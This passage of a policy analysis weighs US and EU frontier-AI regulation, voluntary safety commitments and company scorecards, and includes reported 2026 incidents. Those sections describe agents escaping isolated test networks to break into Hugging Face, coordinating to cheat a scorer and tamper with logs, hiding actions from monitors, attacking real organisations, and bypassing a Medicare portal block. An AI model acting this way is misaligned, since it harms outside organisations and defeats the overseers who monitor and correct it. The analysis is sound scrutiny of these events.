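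The deadline makes this worse. If CAISI could finish 12 evaluations a year and developers submitted 20 models, eight would be released without an evaluation, and those eight would not necessarily be the least dangerous. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. She adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the audits faster than a new private industry could.

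OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism, saying that CAISI should take on new tasks gradually and that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place". But a statute can be in place long before an agency can carry it out. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Her criticism applies less to some duties than to others. She considers disclosure the part most ready to enact, because companies and states have already produced templates, and whistleblower protection one of the easiest to legislate. Congress could therefore pass those duties first and delay preemption until CAISI can do its job.

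OpenAI would get a single national rulebook, and the government could not veto its releases. The company would also help develop the methods CAISI uses to test OpenAI's models. Khan reads another clause as a request for protection from antitrust law when developers share safety information. She warns that competitors could use this protection to coordinate their releases.

By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders seemed to want more than an advisory test. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as writing that progress past successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This sounds closer to government approval, though that depends largely on who would judge the demonstration.

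### Weak rules and false security

Michael Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until someone can prove it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), he argues that light rules do little to prevent extinction directly, because an AI capable of killing everyone could also fool a safety test. He therefore puts q close to zero for extinction, the harm he cares about most. He also regards L as far larger than any sum of money.

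He still sees indirect benefits. Published test results and protected whistleblowers could reveal a frightening failure early enough for governments to act. To enforce a ban, officials would need to know which companies can build advanced AI, and they could begin that monitoring under light rules. Politicians who have passed a small rule may also find a larger one easier to accept.

The same rules could backfire. Politicians might decide they have already dealt with the problem, and campaigners might spend their limited time on a law that changes little. Companies might keep their frameworks weak, or train their models to do well on official tests without making them safer.

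A disclosure law's effect on later laws could easily outweigh its direct effect. Suppose a disclosure law would prevent 2% of the harm and a strict law 50%, and that legislators have a 20% chance of passing the strict law. Without the disclosure law, the expected reduction in harm is 10%. If passing the disclosure law makes legislators complacent and lowers the chance of the strict one to 15%, the expected reduction falls to about 9.2%. If it raises that chance to 25%, the expected reduction rises to 14%.

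Dickens found little evidence on which direction is more likely. The most rigorous research he cites is a 1983 review of experiments on whether people who agree to a small request then agree to a larger one, and its results were mixed. Persuading an individual is also quite different from passing a law. Dickens hopes for the effect that advocates of regulatory caution fear as a ratchet, and California's experience doesn't show whether the effect exists.

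Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong ones much better. He also sees little downside to supporting laws such as SB 53, since no stronger bill was competing with them. But stronger rules aren't necessarily more effective. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues that legislators will almost certainly aim heavy rules at the wrong things and so divert effort from useful safety work. If so, a strict law would increase risk. An approval system would also have to rely on tests that Dickens expects a dangerous model to pass, which is a reason to prefer a ban based on something an inspector can count, such as computing power.

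### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could ever develop or deploy it, and a new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. The United States would also seek international agreements against it.

The temporary pause would affect far more people at first. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is also the EU's threshold. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the new department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Company C, which fine-tunes a large model on medical text and has no duties under the California and New York frontier laws, would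 apparently have to stop. After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Some current employees of AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Such employees know the technology well and risk their careers by speaking out. But they chose to sign, so their statement is weak evidence of what most of their colleagues believe.

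Supporters of the bill put the probability and size of the loss so high that even an enormous cost is acceptable. A pause that cost $1 trillion a year and halved the risk of a $100 trillion loss would be worth having if the yearly risk without it exceeded 2%. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 2.8% a year, which would justify the pause, but over 20 years it is about 1.4% a year, which would not. His phrase could also cover outcomes much less costly than $100 trillion.

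The assumption that a pause halves the risk is even harder to defend. If companies then resume as before, the pause has only postponed the danger. A pause reduces the risk if researchers learn how to control more capable systems in the meantime, or if the new department's rules work. The bill sets no end date for the pause, so a slow department could make it last for years.

The permanent ban has a different weakness, which is that developers would face prison for crossing a threshold they might not recognise beforehand. The sponsors' summary would count a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so a court could decide that a model already on sale qualifies. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to determine when broad improvement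 becomes unacceptable.

Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have a 56-44 Senate majority. That is short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei wants to slow AI development without banning its goal. He summarised his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as a call to slow AI progress enough for safety to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it, and rejects the idea that it is fixed. On this view, a law can lower that probability by giving people time to study each model.

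Amodei proposes that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison makes sense if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one model takes eight months to build its successor, the successor takes four months to build the next, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, never exceeds 16 months. With a 90-day wait before each model can start work, the chain can add at most about four models a year. The rule would hardly affect a company that needs a year to develop each model, but it would slow the company greatly if that time fell to a few weeks.

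A company could weaken this protection by using its older models for research while the newest one waits, so progress would slow less than the example suggests. Anthropic's 14-day version also exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety. Better monitoring, for instance, could make a model both safer and more useful for research.

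Critics also disagree about whom the rule would help. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that large laboratories would end up writing the rules. Anthropic would certainly gain from a law that stopped rivals from overtaking it while it waited. The blogger thezvi, who favors stricter rules, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and says the company is racing to build superintelligence. If he is right, a 90-day wait would give researchers more time to examine a model but no reliable way to tell whether it was safe. The law would also need inspectors who could see which models a company was using for research, since outsiders could not otherwise tell whether it had waited.

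## Whether developers keep safety commitments without a law

If developers reliably keep their safety promises without a law, q in the first section's inequality is small and the case for a law is weaker. The clearest evidence comes from 2023 to 2025, when no US statute on frontier models was yet in force. From January 2026, California's SB 53 makes it harder to tell whether developers are acting voluntarily or complying with the law.

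### The White House and Seoul promises

The White House attached no penalties to the commitments it obtained from AI companies in 2023 and set up no way to check them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that eventually signed. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

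The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, the last to sign, got 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports add up to 8 points out of a possible 48, which is 17%.)

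A zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without disclosing it. The companies had promised to publish their actions for only one of the eight commitments, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some of the 16 companies barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. The scores therefore don't show that companies keep about half their promises.

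We also can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The July version also covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company slightly behind its rivals could release a model without breaking its commitments.

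In May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they agreed to set thresholds for acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they couldn't sufficiently mitigate. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included frameworks from at least 11 companies. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, nevertheless reported that most signatories had fallen short, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. Both findings can be true because the group counted a company as falling short if it missed any component of the promise. A clear promise with a deadline got many companies to publish something. But companies give up much less by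 publishing a framework than by cancelling a model, and the trackers provided little evidence about whether a company would cancel one.

### What company scorecards can and can't measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, guided by 37 indicators. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June. The table gives the overall grades and those for two of the areas. "Existential safety" concerns whether a company has a credible plan for controlling highly advanced AI.

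| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

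The grades depend heavily on judgement. Each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute publishes only the averages. The graders also aren't neutral about regulation. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules in early 2026, and one panel member, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which also campaigns for such rules. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but a panel of sceptics might well have graded existential safety less harshly, since no company has an agreed method to follow there.

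The ranking is more informative than the grades because it shows how much companies differ. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no published safety framework at Mistral. For a legislator, the least careful company may matter more than the average. Suppose four careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and a careless one has a 1% chance. Halving the risk at the careless company removes 0.5 percentage points of the 1.4-point total, while halving it at all four others removes only 0.2. A law could therefore be worthwhile even if most developers already do everything it requires, but it would have to cover the careless one. The revenue test in the state laws could exempt a young, careless company.

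Mistral came last despite being based in the EU, which has the most demanding law now in force. Its ranking is weak evidence about whether the law works, because the EU could not fine anyone under these duties until August 2026, two months after the panel's evidence ended. The institute also observed that five companies, including xAI, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Some progress that looks voluntary may therefore be preparation for a law.

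Another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures only how much companies disclose. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The first edition scored ten developers, while *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored the 14 that agreed to supply reports, out of 19 contacted. Some of the rise could therefore come from leaving out companies that refused to cooperate, and some of the later fall could come from changes in who was scored or what was asked. The large developers ranked in the middle in 2025. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

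The 2025 index and the study of the White House commitments are also not fully independent of each other. Kevin Klyman worked on both, and Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the study, helped create the index. Both projects score public documents in much the same way.

Public documents can also omit serious gaps. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had not been monitoring all the training and other runs in which its models used tools. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's panel had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The panel was grading a different activity, so it wasn't necessarily wrong, but readers of its scorecard could not have known about the gap.

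### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that many others copied. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also has an appendix on commitments relating to competitors.

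Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to an automatic trigger. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

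The argument about competitors is the same as in the two-firm game, and it is reasonable. If Anthropic paused and a less careful company took the lead, the world might be no safer. But every leading company can make this argument about the others, so none of them would ever have to stop. A promise to pause is most useful when competitive pressure discourages pausing, and Anthropic dropped its promise because of that pressure.

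The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of these companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. A conditional pledge can still work if each company can see what the others are doing, as in the repeated version of the game.

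SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic made the change, but the law did not prevent it because it lets developers weaken their own frameworks. A stronger law would set minimum requirements that companies can't rewrite.

### Restraint in 2026

Companies also acted cautiously several times in 2026 when no law clearly required it. In April, less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, before anyone was known to have used the model in an attack. A scorecard based only on written promises would have shown Anthropic becoming less careful. Such promises can therefore understate a company's caution as well as overstate it.

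OpenAI's conduct that summer is harder to interpret, because it held back for several reasons.

- Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, it stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then restored this work piece by piece.
- On 7 August, it said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. It slowed Astra's development until it had better safeguards.
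- On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it intended to release. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.
- In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.
- In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

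OpenAI's Astra model is the best evidence that a company's own rules can restrain it. OpenAI found the problem in its own evaluations before release, and its framework required it to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote that this restraint brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

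But OpenAI also decided when the delay should end, and outsiders could read its reasons but not overrule the decision. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber capabilities initially limited to a group of testers.

The training pauses are weaker evidence, because both followed incidents. Anthropic similarly paused some of its own work after models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and by September it had resumed most of that work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Learning from a small accident is useful, but it does not protect against a first accident that is irreversible.

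OpenAI's first pause also didn't solve the problem. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under stricter security rules. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

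METR and the safety research group Redwood Research had more access than the public. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

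All of this happened while developers were under some legal pressure. If OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, ignoring the framework over Astra could also have broken California law. The EU's duties applied too, though the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. In June the federal government had shown that it would use export controls against a model that worried it, which gave every developer a reason to look careful. A White House official said that OpenAI told the administration about Astra's delay voluntarily, but it is impossible to know what OpenAI would have done if no government had been watching.

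The restraint also came from the companies that already did best on the scorecards. It shows that the leaders sometimes make real sacrifices for safety, which lowers q for a rule that only requires them to do the same things. It is almost no evidence about how the companies at the bottom would act, and even the leaders slowed down rather than stopped.

### The White House Accord

The newest voluntary promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

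1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

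The first layer covers training as well as release, so it applies to the kind of internal work that led to the 2026 pauses. That improves on promises that mostly concern released models. But the Accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

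Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public check whether they are kept. The original Accord was imprecise, but the government has since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports what the administration and the six companies agreed at their meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

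Anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by December 31, but the auditor's quality is much harder to judge because its reports go to the company's own board. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so the companies had not yet kept or broken these promises. Of the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index, only xAI is part of the Accord.

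## What capability tests and incidents show about the danger

No known AI incident has killed 50 people or done $1 billion in damage, so nobody can estimate p, the yearly probability of grave harm, by counting past disasters. The evidence is indirect. Researchers test what models can do when asked to attack a network or help a beginner in a laboratory. Detailed reports published since July 2026 also describe AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) breaking into organisations that had no part in their assigned tasks.

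### Tests of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to control completely. Claude Mythos Preview took full control in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) did so in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better, since two equally capable models would differ by this much about one time in four. But any success rate well above zero is useful to an attacker. At 30% per attempt, someone who can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming nobody notices the failures. AISI's network had no active defenders, so the result is alarming for a small company with neglected security but much less informative about a bank.

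In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The April 2025 version of the framework reserves that level for models that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given a broad goal. If OpenAI is right, Astra could threaten even organisations with active defenders. But OpenAI wrote the definition and made the judgement, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. A frightening rating can serve as advertising, though this one also delayed a valuable product.

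### A biology trial with 153 novices

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate making a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other could use only ordinary internet resources. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains.

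This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can enable anyone to make a bioweapon. But so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that AI reduced success.

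The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. Because the participants were novices, the trial can't show how much a current model would help someone who already has laboratory skills.

All these tests measure what a model can do when a person wants it to. They are most relevant to misuse after release, by a customer or someone who has stolen the model, and show little about what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm.

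### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products, on machines that were meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the isolation and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

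The agents in the OpenAI incident were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that the incident involved about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any task, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Their attack on another company was unnecessary, because OpenAI's own scorer didn't apply the check they were trying to defeat.

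The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It told the police and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The company connected it to the attack the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

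OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Security staff rebuilt it by 8 July without understanding what the agents had been using it for, and agents were communicating through it again the same day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In July, it already monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests.

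### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, a Claude model had gained access to real organisations' systems.

The testers hid a piece of information on a fictional company's network and asked Claude to break in and find it. They told Claude it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests.

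In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

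Anthropic informed Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but its later assessment was harsher. It found that its models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

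In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Independent investigation matters because the company's first explanation, published within ten days of starting its search, proved too generous.

### The Medicare portal

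On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around a block on some information in an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

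How OpenAI reported the breach caused more anger than the breach itself. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company reported it about four weeks later, on 10 September, by e-mailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first looked at the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the e-mail.

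At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not disclosed it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. The company seems to have learned from the episode, because it reported a later case in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

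### Most of this harm arose before release

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened in testing, and the Medicare breach happened in training or evaluation. None of them involved a customer. OpenAI traced some of the behaviour at Hugging Face to training, where its agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems and had sometimes received higher rewards for it.

Developers switch off safeguards in these tests to find out what the underlying model can do. The released product is usually much safer in this respect. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic says the cyber safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

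A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would therefore have missed all of this. Pre-deployment approval has the same problem, because the harm occurred during the kind of test that an approval would rely on. A law that required more hacking tests could increase the danger if nobody secured the test environments. Government tests can go wrong too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that AISI reported its own incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

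The same facts count against the claim that developers have the risk under control. OpenAI took about nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and up to eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach. Anthropic took around seven months to find its January incident. These two companies scored highest on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard in the previous section.

These cases don't show that most AI harm arises before release, though. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, but the Anthropic and Medicare incidents came to light because the developers searched their own internal records, where misuse by customers would rarely appear. Anthropic disclosed a case of customer misuse in November 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. Developers that haven't searched their internal records also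 can't disclose any incidents that a search would have found.

### What the laws would have required

The table applies the reporting rules described earlier to each case, assuming the models were large enough for the laws to cover them. No regulator has published a decision on any of these incidents, so the entries are interpretations of the rules and could be wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | Medicare portal |
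|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Testing, after similar behaviour in training | Testing | Training or evaluation |
| Report under SB 53? | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not |
| Report under the RAISE Act, had it been in force? | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not |
| Report under the EU Code? | Probably | Probably, for the worst | Doubtful, because the harm was minor |
| Would an existing duty have prevented it? | Unlikely | Possibly, under the EU's duties | Unlikely |

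Nobody was hurt, so under the state laws only deception of the developer could have made these incidents reportable. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer. A lawyer could argue that this was deception to get around OpenAI's controls and that it revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but another could answer that the agents were only cheating on a test. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, so it would be much harder to require Anthropic to report its incidents.

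If SB 53 applied to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, two weeks after it told the public. California keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

The EU Code's reporting rule for serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if no one is injured, and its five-day deadline would have required Anthropic to report by 29 July, a day before its public statement. But the Act regulates companies that put models on the EU market, and it is less clear how far its duties extend to a research model that is never released.

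The FRONTIER Act's wider definition would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in and, depending on what counts as a loss of control, the others too.

None of these reporting rules would have solved Australia's problem, because they require a developer to tell a regulator in California, New York or Brussels, but not the organisation that its model broke into. OpenAI could have met every deadline without Medicare's operator learning of the break-in.

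Australia had no reporting rule for such cases, so OpenAI was following its own voluntary standard. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It now plans to launch an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The review only asks officials to consider requiring reports and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), though some press accounts treat mandatory reporting as settled.

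### Would any existing duty have prevented them?

SB 53 was already in force and required OpenAI to explain in its safety framework how it manages the risks of internal use. But the law lets the company decide what to put in the framework. It didn't require OpenAI to monitor its tests as closely as its training runs, and OpenAI could break the law on this point only by breaking a promise it had chosen to make. The confidential summaries that developers send to the state wouldn't have helped much, because they contain the company's own assessments, and the leaders who handled the early July outage didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May.

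The EU's duties to mitigate risks and secure models are stronger as written. They might have led someone to check the network settings in Anthropic's tests, which would probably have been enough. Anthropic says careful checks of every route to the internet, or live monitoring of the logs, could have revealed the problem sooner.

A similar check would have done less at OpenAI, which had tested its isolation before agents got past it through flaws nobody knew about. Live monitoring was the more promising safeguard. OpenAI has since required it for tests and training runs in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must normally pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A government could make such practices legal duties. The rule would have a higher q than a duty to publish a framework, but also a higher C,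 because the monitoring takes a lot of computing power.

The Medicare breach is the hardest of the three to prevent with rules. The agent needed the internet for its research, so it couldn't be isolated, and a company would have little reason to classify such an ordinary task as dangerous.

The agent broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is a problem for advocates of regulatory caution who would rely on laws against hacking. Those laws work best against a person who meant to break in, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

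### No mass harm so far

Someone who favours caution can reply that all this hacking produced no mass harm and that the companies found and fixed the faults.

The lack of a disaster so far is only slightly reassuring. If the yearly probability of a disaster were 1%, the chance of three years without one would be 97%. Even at 20% a year, it would be about one half. The record is therefore good evidence against very high estimates of the yearly probability, but almost no evidence on whether it is 1% or zero. The models were also much less capable for most of that time.

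The claim that companies found the faults is only partly true. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself before OpenAI did. Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, whose automatic defences removed it without Anthropic's help. OpenAI also had difficulty fixing the faults. In September, after the company had tightened its security, another of its research models gained limited internet access.

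These outside defences support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience, since they limited the damage without any AI-specific rule. But they worked against agents that were looking for test answers. An agent controlled by someone who wanted to do damage could have used the same access very differently.

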